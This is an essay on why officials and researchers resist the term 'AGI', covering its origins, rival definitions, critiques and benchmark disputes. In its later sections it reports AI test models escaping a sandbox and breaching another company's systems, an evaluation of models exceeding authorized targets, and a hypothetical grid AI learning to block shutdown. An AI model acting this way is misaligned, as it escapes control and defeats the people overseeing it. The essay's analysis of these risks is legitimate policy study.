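# Why policymakers and experts often resist the term "AGI" and the framing of AGI risk in official settings

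## What "AGI" means and what people reject when they reject it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical or emerging AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Many of the largest AI companies have made it their goal. Yet many officials who would have to govern such systems avoid the term, as do many researchers, and some of them dismiss warnings of catastrophe that use it. They do so partly because the term has no settled meaning. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts the definitions then in use and argues that each rests on a judgement about what matters, such as whether paid work counts for more than other work or whether a machine must be able to handle physical objects.

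### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about war, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The paper is mostly about molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. Gubrud warned that rival states with such machines could multiply their arsenals within days, and that each would feel pressure to strike first. Gubrud saw advanced AI as a second route to the same danger. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

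Gubrud was concerned with machines that could replace people, whether or not they were conscious or resembled a brain. People limit the pace of an arms race because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. A machine that could run a mine, fly an aircraft and plan a battle would remove that limit. Gubrud also noted the argument that machines would escape human control, but was more frightened that hostile states might use them against each other. The term that many officials now think unsuited to government business began in an argument about defence policy.

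The people who made the term popular had not read that paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends to ask for a better one, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. One alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's work was "weak", and philosophers already used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001.

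Legg and Goertzel wanted a name for research that aimed beyond narrow tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes the term as a reaction to projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which had come to stand for the whole field. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told the magazine that the term was "a pejorative" because it split researchers into those pursuing the real goal and those wasting their effort on games. Those who pursued the broader goal also struggled to be taken seriously. They had come through an AI winter, a period in which funding and esteem for the field fell after large promises failed, and Goertzel recalled to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that anyone who talked then about building thinking machines was considered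 "a nutcase". By 2013, attitudes had shifted enough for Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, to ask Goertzel for lessons on founding an academic discipline.

Critics call the term "AGI" vague, but Goertzel, who popularized it, had already acknowledged that it was imprecise. He wrote that no real system is fully general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means. Legg and a co-author had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

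### Three definitions, three yardsticks

Gubrud's test is whether a machine can stand in for people in factories and armies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, chose an economic test for its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition determines when a promise in the same charter takes effect. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, and gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

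The definition of AGI has not stayed fixed. OpenAI's later web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops the charter's references to autonomy and work. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists two financial definitions. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, uses 10% growth in world output. METR's own working definition is AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last for months. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 give AGI less weight than the charter did, although they still mention "other AGI efforts".

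*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, tries to replace the single threshold for AGI with a scale. It rates a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of non-physical tasks it can do. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "expert" system the 90th and an "exceptional" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as AGI at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The scale measures what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. This is a deliberate departure from OpenAI's test, which the researchers read as implying that a system must overcome legal and social obstacles and be deployed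 in the economy before it counts as AGI.

Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or specify what share of them a system must pass. Later attempts have filled these gaps in different ways. Burnell and colleagues propose testing ten mental faculties and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, who are easier to outperform than adults who already have the skill in question. A separate team led by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety also used ten categories and, according to Fortune (2026), gave GPT-5, OpenAI's August 2025 model, a score of 57%.

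An official who asks whether AGI exists yet will get an answer that depends mostly on whom they ask, because definitions differ so widely. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and other chatbots of 2023 "emerging AGI", one step below the "competent" level that they thought best matched older ideas of the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that year that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Those models failed the charter's test, since they did not outperform people at most paid work, and they were not close to passing Gubrud's. When OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model meant AGI had arrived or was imminent, Musser could fairly answer that by some older definitions this had happened years earlier, and that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

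### Superintelligence, frontier AI and general-purpose AI

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, places AGI at roughly the level of the median individual and superintelligence far above that. Under its informal test, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

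The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters for any argument about danger. Morris and colleagues expected job losses at the "expert" level but thought most worries about extinction applied to "exceptional" and "superhuman" systems. Someone can therefore accept that AGI in the median-person sense is here and still regard human extinction as a question about more capable systems. In everyday use, people often blur the distinction. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now mention AGI really mean superintelligence, and *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, gives both terms a single definition. Since September 2026, the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence", with capitals, as its name for all artificial intelligence, whatever its level.

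Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so a model can lose the label. Morris and colleagues counted Llama 2 as a frontier model in 2023, but it is nowhere near the frontier now. General-purpose AI, a term used in EU law and international reports, means AI that can do many different tasks, though not necessarily as well as a person. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio makes the same distinction, describing general-purpose systems as already existing and improving, and human-level ability as the likely result of that trend.

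Official papers often use one of these milder terms, and companies have done the same when addressing officials. In April 2018, the month OpenAI published its charter, its strategy and communications director, Clark (2018), told the US Congress in written testimony that the organisation existed to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits all of humanity. The charter uses the term "artificial general intelligence" when stating the same mission.

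### The word, the forecast and the risk

People who "don't buy AGI" may be objecting to the word, a prediction or a warning, and an argument against one may not weaken the other two.

Objections to the word are about language and reputation, not about what AI systems will be able to do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people, and that AGI is "a very good marketing slogan". In the same article, the computer scientist Pei Wang said that nobody could write a regulation to fit all the definitions at once, which is the objection that matters most in government. A writer for Tech Policy Press suspected a motive behind the definitions, saying they mostly suit the people trying to build AGI. To others the word sounds disreputable, as it did when Goertzel's contemporaries thought him a crank.

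Objections to the forecast go out of date quickly. In May 2025, a New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* reported that many scientists thought AGI would need a new idea beyond existing neural networks. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, said that the technology then being built was "not sufficient to get there". Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have since proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. People who still doubt the forecast tend to name an ability that AI lacks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser in September 2026 that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models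 are trained on.

Some people also reject the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a society or larger, up to human extinction. Some of them expect less dramatic effects. Genewein and colleagues cite the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that even AGI might prove a "normal technology", with effects about as large as those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. Others object to the attention the claim receives. An essay on security specialist Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security (2023), called the hype about hypothetical existential risks "a misguided bet with our future". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has argued that those who voice such fears most loudly have done as much as anyone to accelerate the industry. This objection concerns the effects of the warnings, so it could be correct even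 if the danger were real.

Someone can reject the term "AGI" and still worry about the risks it is used to describe. In an invented case, a deputy director at a national electricity regulator strikes "AGI" out of a draft paper on AI, with the marginal note "science fiction, and nobody can define it". The same official then adds a rule that any grid company letting AI software balance supply and demand must prove every quarter that its staff can switch the software off and run the network by hand, because a system instructed to prevent outages might learn to block the shutdown command. The official is worried about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This worry doesn't depend on when machines will match people at most tasks, and METR also notes that such risks could come, to a lesser degree, from systems short of AGI. A campaigner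 who saw only the deletions would wrongly assume that the official was sceptical about loss of control, which is the part that matters for safety.

The evidence on why people resist "AGI" also needs careful reading, because each kind shows something different. Published arguments give the reasons people are willing to state publicly, which may not be the ones that motivate them. Sociologists and historians can trace how reputation, funding and past failures shaped those reasons, though they must infer motives from records that others left. Surveys can show how common a belief was among respondents on a given date, but a question about when AGI will arrive doesn't measure how worried respondents are about it. Official documents show which words survived drafting and seldom explain why. The US order on "Super Intelligence" is evidence that a government changed its vocabulary, but a single case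 offers no comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Experiments do offer that comparison, because researchers can vary the wording and hold the rest constant, though participants may react differently from ministers who have budgets to defend. People who brief lawmakers have watched the actual audience, but they also want something from it and choose which meetings to describe.

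## Published arguments against the term, and the replies

Sixteen researchers, some at Google and the AI company Hugging Face, have published one of the fullest cases against the term. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing worthwhile goals. AI research already had all six problems, but the paper argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

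### Six traps

People fall into the *Illusion of Consensus* when they share a term and wrongly assume that they share a goal. A reporter does this by repeating a company's claim to be close to AGI without asking what the company means by the term. Scholars of privacy and fairness accept that people with different values will define those words differently. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to be equally open about their aims.

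*Supercharging Bad Science* concerns experiments in which researchers haven't specified what they are looking for, so almost any result can count as success. One team, for example, built a model that could link particular objects with their wider visual context, and called this evidence of "imagination" without asking whether it resembled the human faculty. A vague goal also makes it easier for researchers to present a chance finding as something they had set out to test.

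*Presuming Value-Neutrality* means treating a choice about values as a technical matter. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, later proposed a "universal" measure of intelligence with Marcus Hutter. Any such measure ranks some abilities above others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that such proposals leave that ranking unexamined.

In a *Goal Lottery*, a field pursues a goal because of money, luck or circumstance, regardless of its merits. The test in OpenAI's charter, "economically valuable work", is an example. A company has obvious reasons to want machines that pass that test, but those reasons don't show that a whole science should pursue the same goal.

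*Generality Debt* is named after technical debt, the extra work programmers create for later when they take shortcuts. Developers who promise a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning. They also borrow Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's point that engineers test a product under its standard operating conditions, which a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment" does not have.

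*Normalized Exclusion* is the habit of leaving out people who know the subject or will be affected by the results. Developers often say that AGI will replace experts in many fields, and news outlets repeat the claim without asking those experts. The $100 billion profit threshold is another example, because two companies chose it and it measures only what matters to them.

All six traps are reasons not to use "AGI" as a research goal, but they are not reasons to expect slower progress or less danger. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting more goals, making them more specific, and having a wider group of people choose them.

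They also consider the reply that researchers could define AGI better. They concede that Morris and colleagues largely avoid the Illusion of Consensus by setting out the disagreements openly, and that they can't rule out a version of AGI that escapes the other traps too. But they argue that "intelligence" and "generality" sound like solutions to everything, so people will keep reading hopes and fears into the term however carefully researchers define it.

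### Can a better definition rescue the word?

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, is the most prominent attempt to do so. It sets out the ten-category test on which GPT-5 scored 57%. The 33 people who signed it include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims. People who disagree widely about AI can evidently still agree on how to measure it. A percentage also gives them something specific to argue about. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article that Hendrycks helped to draft, uses the definition to assess which abilities are still missing.

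The computer scientist Andrew Ng doubts that a new definition can displace the old one in people's minds. In *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence*, Ng imagines a scientist who defines sentience so narrowly that a robot qualifies by recognizing itself in a mirror. News outlets would announce a sentient machine, and readers would understand the word as they always had. Ng later called AGI a term of hype in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), but still proposed a test for it, the "Turing-AGI Test".

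Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI systems' abilities grow gradually in number and quality, so any definition of AGI draws an arbitrary line, even if human level is a natural place for it. An arbitrary line can still be useful. Many countries let people vote at 18, although their judgement doesn't suddenly change on that birthday. But everyone measures age in the same way, and there is no agreed way to measure AGI yet.

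Another reply accepts that the term is vague and tries to explain why. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a destination that is clear from afar and blurred close up. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the same idea with a trip to New York. Travellers who live far away easily agree to buy plane tickets. As the trip approaches, they find that some meant the state and others the city, and then they have to choose a neighbourhood, a theatre and seats. On this view, people disagree about whether AGI has arrived because it is very close.

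The comparison explains how a word that was good enough in 2002 could fail in 2026, but it is weaker as evidence that AGI is near. Legg collected his 70-odd definitions of intelligence when no machine came close to meeting them, so disagreement alone proves little. Now, however, informed people disagree about particular systems they can use and test.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, starts from a similar picture in *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026) and concludes that people should stop using the word. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was still far from all of them, the term was a helpful way to point beyond the narrow systems of the time, such as spam filters. The best systems now meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. Toner thinks the term had stopped being useful by 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. If AI had improved evenly,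 as a child does between preschool and university, it would have met most definitions at about the same time. Instead AI is "jagged", far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so it could meet one definition years before the next.

Toner would rather name the specific event and say why it matters. AI that does all AI research could cause very rapid further progress. AI as adaptable as people could permanently destroy jobs. AI that can supply its own energy and chips would no longer need people and could get rid of them. Toner clearly still takes the risk seriously, as does Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's neural networks. Bengio signed the Hendrycks definition in 2025, but by February 2026 he doubted that AGI was a useful idea because AI's abilities are so jagged, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). In the same remarks, he warned that AI might already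 have dangerous capabilities.

The vagueness objection is therefore a sound criticism of the word, but it doesn't weaken the case for the forecast or the risk. The unevenness of AI capabilities is even a reason to worry sooner, since a system could become dangerous in one respect long before it matched people in most others.

### Whom the word serves

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Tech Policy Press in June 2025 that the term's vagueness is convenient for people raising money. Nobody can hold a company to a promise with no fixed content, so executives can collect billions in investment and public spending without having to show that they delivered. Hanna and Bender cite Schmidt's suggestion that AI's emissions needn't worry anyone because AGI will solve climate change. They also say such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House had just passed as part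 of a funding bill.

The AI Now Institute made a related complaint that year about policy debate, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Unlike people who promised earlier technical fixes for social problems, those who promise AGI don't have to explain how their fix would work, because a sufficiently clever machine would presumably find the answer itself. By that reasoning, a government might stop funding science because AGI will soon make the discoveries. The institute also thinks that talk of AGI gives authority to AI experts at the expense of people who know the subject in question, such as nurses who want a say in how AI is introduced into patient care. Brian Merchant, in a report for the institute, found that nobody could understand the business models of generative AI companies without the idea of AGI. The institute adds that a goal that always seems close keeps investors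 paying for chips and data centres.

However, a company's motives for promoting AGI don't determine whether its products work. Hanna and Bender listed autonomous science among the things that believers in AGI wrongly expect from programs that predict words. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by September 2026. Nobody has explained how AGI would deliver the promised cuts in emissions, though, and an official can demand that explanation whether or not the proposal uses the term.

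Both critiques also fail to identify a law or budget that would have turned out differently if companies had used another name. Members of Congress who voted for the ban on state laws may have been thinking about AGI, or may simply have wanted one set of rules for the whole country.

The marketing objection is a criticism of the word and the people who profit from it. AI Now makes a similar argument about warnings of extinction, which it says speed the industry up by making flawed systems look all-powerful and encouraging the idea of an arms race with China. But a system can be both unreliable and dangerous.

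### Would anyone notice AGI arriving?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", go further than critics who want a clearer definition. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that the confusion arises because people care about AGI for the effects they expect it to have on the world, but have to define it by the properties of a machine, which are only loosely linked to those effects.

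Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first explosion made it obvious that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and it affected world politics immediately. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be that obvious or its effects that immediate. They say the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter describes the state of the world, not a property of a system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which they should not. Definitions based on a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, are hard to check. Definitions based on benchmarks reward developers for building systems that do well on the benchmark and may do little else. So people could identify AGI only after seeing what it had done.

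The economy would not change quickly either. Electricity and computing took decades to spread because businesses had to invent products, train workers and reorganize. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if a company announces AGI, policymakers have no reason to do anything differently.

*Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (Center for a New American Security), reaches much the same conclusion for the United States. It welcomes the absence of "AGI" from the White House's AI Action Plan and calls the term arbitrary, relevant perhaps to industry insiders but not to the main questions of national policy. It says the government should concentrate on careful, evidence-based use of AI, and remarks that alarming headlines bring AI labs more users and revenue.

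The argument from slow adoption is strongest for jobs and growth, since an organization such as a hospital may need ten years to reorganize itself around AI. It is much weaker for attacks, because a criminal needs only the model to break into the hospital's computers.

In a separate argument about catastrophic risk, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning the tasks it can do, from its power, meaning what its surroundings allow it to change. They argue that however capable AI becomes, people can refuse to let it act without oversight, and businesses will usually want to refuse. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that tested this argument. Models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and breached Hugging Face's systems (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The models used their capabilities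 to take power that OpenAI had not given them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had built a poor sandbox and that they recommend better oversight. They could also point to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wrote a test based on the incident that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its instructions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. How reliably people can contain such systems remains in dispute, and no definition of AGI will settle that. CNAS researchers responded to the escape with a commentary titled *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*. Its summary describes what the models did and doesn't mention AGI.

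CNAS mostly objects to the word, though it also has some doubt about forecasts of sudden upheaval. Narayanan and Kapoor think the label is useless, expect even very capable systems to have slow effects, and deny that there is a point beyond which people can't stay in control. They acknowledge that they might be wrong about AI that improves itself faster and faster, and want early warning systems for it.

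### Companies drop the word, then announce AGI

By early 2026, AI companies had backed away from the term. In *AI Companies Shift Away from "AGI" Terminology in Marketing and Communications*, Hayden Field reports this shift at OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and links it to hype, unrealistic expectations and possible attention from regulators.

In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the term "ridiculous and meaningless" and apologized for having popularized it, according to Foundation Capital's *Decoding AGI*. Altman said people would never agree on when AGI had arrived. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has "always disliked" the term, according to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 be the year that the AI industry stops crowing about AGI?* Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* calls it imprecise and laden with science-fiction baggage and hype, and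 uses "powerful AI" instead. Gizmodo was unconvinced by another explanation circulating when its article appeared, that AGI had become too modest a goal.

This retreat strengthens the vagueness objection, since even the people who had gained most from the word conceded that it was vague. It complicates the marketing objection, because if companies depended on the word to attract money, they should have been reluctant to give it up, though it may also have stopped working as a slogan.

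Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2025 that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. At the time, it would have had very large implications for at least one business, Microsoft, whose agreement with OpenAI let OpenAI's board declare AGI achieved and so end Microsoft's rights to its technology. On 27 April 2026, according to natlikethat in *Why there is no AGI*, the two companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032. A declaration of AGI then no longer had any effect under that contract.

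On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced GPT-6 Astra to reporters. Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days earlier, Altman had told a podcast that AGI was "like an irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a machine-written blog post that lists the Guardian among its sources.

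Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded. He responded to the news that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips by writing on X that AGI had arrived (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*). The title of TechSpot's article, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, makes the commercial interest clear. Huang had made the claim earlier that year on a podcast with Lex Fridman, who at least offered a test, asking whether an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang said yes, then added, according to pontifexaaman in *The Bridge to AGI*, that many people use the AI products in question for a couple of months before interest "kind of dies away".

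In September neither Huang nor Brockman named a test that Astra had passed. Without one, nobody can check the declaration, the problem Hanna and Bender had complained about.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI's announcement did include a benchmark with "AGI" in its name. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into an unfamiliar two-dimensional game without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the aim. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra* that the percentage score measures how efficiently the model plays compared with a panel of people, not the share of games it wins. OpenAI's previous model had scored 7.8%.

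ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, passes on its moves and manages what it remembers. The Standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the "Provider Adapter", and OpenAI's announcement highlighted that score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, identifies the Provider Adapter as OpenAI's and adds that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

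Both scores are real, and both are far above 7.8%. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it keeps the surrounding software the same. The adapter shows what Astra can do with software that suits it, which may be closer to what a paying customer would get.

A yes-or-no label cannot capture this difference. If a legislature placed special duties on the developer of any system that scored 80% or more on ARC-AGI-3, the law would cover Astra with one harness but not with the other, even though the model was the same. A developer would submit the lower score to avoid the duties, or advertise the higher one to impress investors. Because AGI has no agreed measurement, as a voting age does, the drafters would have to say whether the law applied to the model alone or to the model with its software, and which software counted.

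A graded scale loses less information, but someone still has to specify the software. It does make the narrowness of the result easier to see. On the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed, a near-perfect score on puzzle games would show excellent performance on a narrow set of tasks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. The score also doesn't settle whether Astra meets the charter's economic test. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no Astra result on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work.

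François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, says AGI will exist when nobody can create any more tasks that are easy for people and impossible for AI, a criterion Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by December 2026, again only with a provider adapter. Even a perfect score doesn't meet Chollet's criterion, under which the next step is to try to write a harder test.

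OpenAI did apply a yes-or-no label to Astra when it classed the model as "critical" for cybersecurity. In Fried's summary, this means that the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. As a result, OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. The label refers to a specific ability that OpenAI had decided in advance would matter, and it would have applied whether or not anyone thought Astra was AGI.

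## Sociological and historical studies of the resistance

Most published arguments against "AGI" date from the 2020s, but AI researchers were wary of talk about human-level machines decades before companies raised money to build them. Historians and sociologists look for older causes of the resistance, including how scientists protect their reputations and how audiences judge a message's funders.

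### The AI winters and the cost of big promises

Early AI researchers made big promises. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a foundation then deciding how seriously to take the risks of advanced AI, and dated the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. In 1967, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% within 50.

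In 1966 an advisory committee found that machines could not translate general scientific text and would not be able to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report that led Britain to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. He knew of no further expert survey on the question until 2005. When interest in AI revived in the early 1980s, some of the older researchers warned younger colleagues against overclaiming.

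The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, describes what scientists stand to gain from such caution. He uses "boundary work" to mean scientists' efforts to separate respectable science from everything else, usually by crediting science with qualities that a rival lacks. Success brings them authority, jobs and research money, and lets them deny these to people they call pseudoscientists. Gieryn's main example is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, whose rivals were the clergy and engineers. The clergy led national prayers against cattle plague and cholera, so Tyndall backed a proposal to have the nation pray for the patients of one hospital and see whether fewer of them died. Engineers posed a different problem because many people thought that steam engines and telegraphs owed nothing to science, so Tyndall had to describe science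 differently for each rival. Gieryn concludes that the boundary is not fixed and that scientists redraw it as their interests change.

AI researchers of the 1970s were close to the wrong side of that boundary. Drew McDermott, one of them, wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Scientists in that position can gain respect by distancing themselves from colleagues who make wilder claims. Minsky had already had to do something similar after Life magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. He denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. His denial is believable, since the same article described a Stanford robot as ready to explore the moon for months when it could hardly get down a straight corridor. He evidently thought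 such a forecast could do harm if it went unanswered.

Boundary work would explain why researchers went quiet, but they may simply have learned that the problem was hard and honestly lowered their forecasts. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled finding "explosive growth" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory in 1974. A few years later, methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems.

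The best evidence that reputation also mattered comes from people who kept talking about human-level AI. Ben Goertzel's recollection that they were considered "a nutcase" describes how colleagues treated them rather than whether their forecasts were sound. But he was an outsider, and may remember the insult better than the reasons for it. Money alone doesn't explain the silence. Funding recovered, and one historian of the field counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years, but Muehlhauser finds that the excitement of the early 1980s was about expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to one narrow job. The histories show that failed promises changed how researchers talked, but not how much of that change was due to embarrassment.

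As Gieryn would expect, the boundary has moved since then. The president of OpenAI can now welcome reporters to "the AGI era" without risking his job. But some of the stigma remains. MIT Technology Review included AGI in a series on conspiracy theories and compared waiting for it to waiting for the Second Coming or a UFO.

### Distrust of the companies and the donors

Officials hear about AGI mainly from companies that want to build it and from groups that want to prevent a disaster, and may distrust both.

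Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes the companies' promotion of AGI as "deep hype", a promise to transform civilization at some unspecified time. Nothing that happens now can prove such a promise wrong, whereas ordinary hype is attached to a product and fades if the product disappoints. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise, including what AGI means, when it will arrive and how it will make money. Belsunces Gonçalves blames venture capital for much of this, because investors encourage founders to overpromise, and agrees with the AI Now Institute that warnings of extinction help the companies, adding that such warnings make executives look like responsible guardians.

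An official who believed this would have good reason to discount both the promises and the warnings. But Belsunces Gonçalves studied the public statements of AGI's promoters and did not ask any officials what they believed, so the theory offers a possible cause of their resistance but doesn't show that it is an actual one. The paper also wrongly describes a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development as a sequel to Sam Altman's Senate testimony that May, although the letter came out in March. And some forecasts of AGI are easy to check. Shane Legg's 2011 estimate, which the paper quotes, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, now little more than a year away.

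People who warn about AI have attracted suspicion for different reasons. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe them as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its members are effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good, or longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations. Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities that hold the community together: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They give the hypothetical example of a student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, and keeps reading them after taking a job at an AI company.

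Such a career path can make the warnings harder to judge from outside. If a forecaster, a think-tank analyst and a company researcher all give a minister the same estimate, they seem to be offering three independent opinions, but all three may have got the estimate from the same forum.

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes how efforts to build AGI and warnings about it were closely connected from the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organizations to work on the risk of extinction from AI, was founded in 2000 to speed up the development of AGI and turned to its dangers only in 2005. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced the founders of DeepMind to the institute's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. The paper also reports criticisms that the AI risk movement is a "near-monoculture"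 and that few members of its pioneering institutes had a background in technical AI research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests, more gently, that safety researchers escaped the drawbacks of academia by building their own institutions but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

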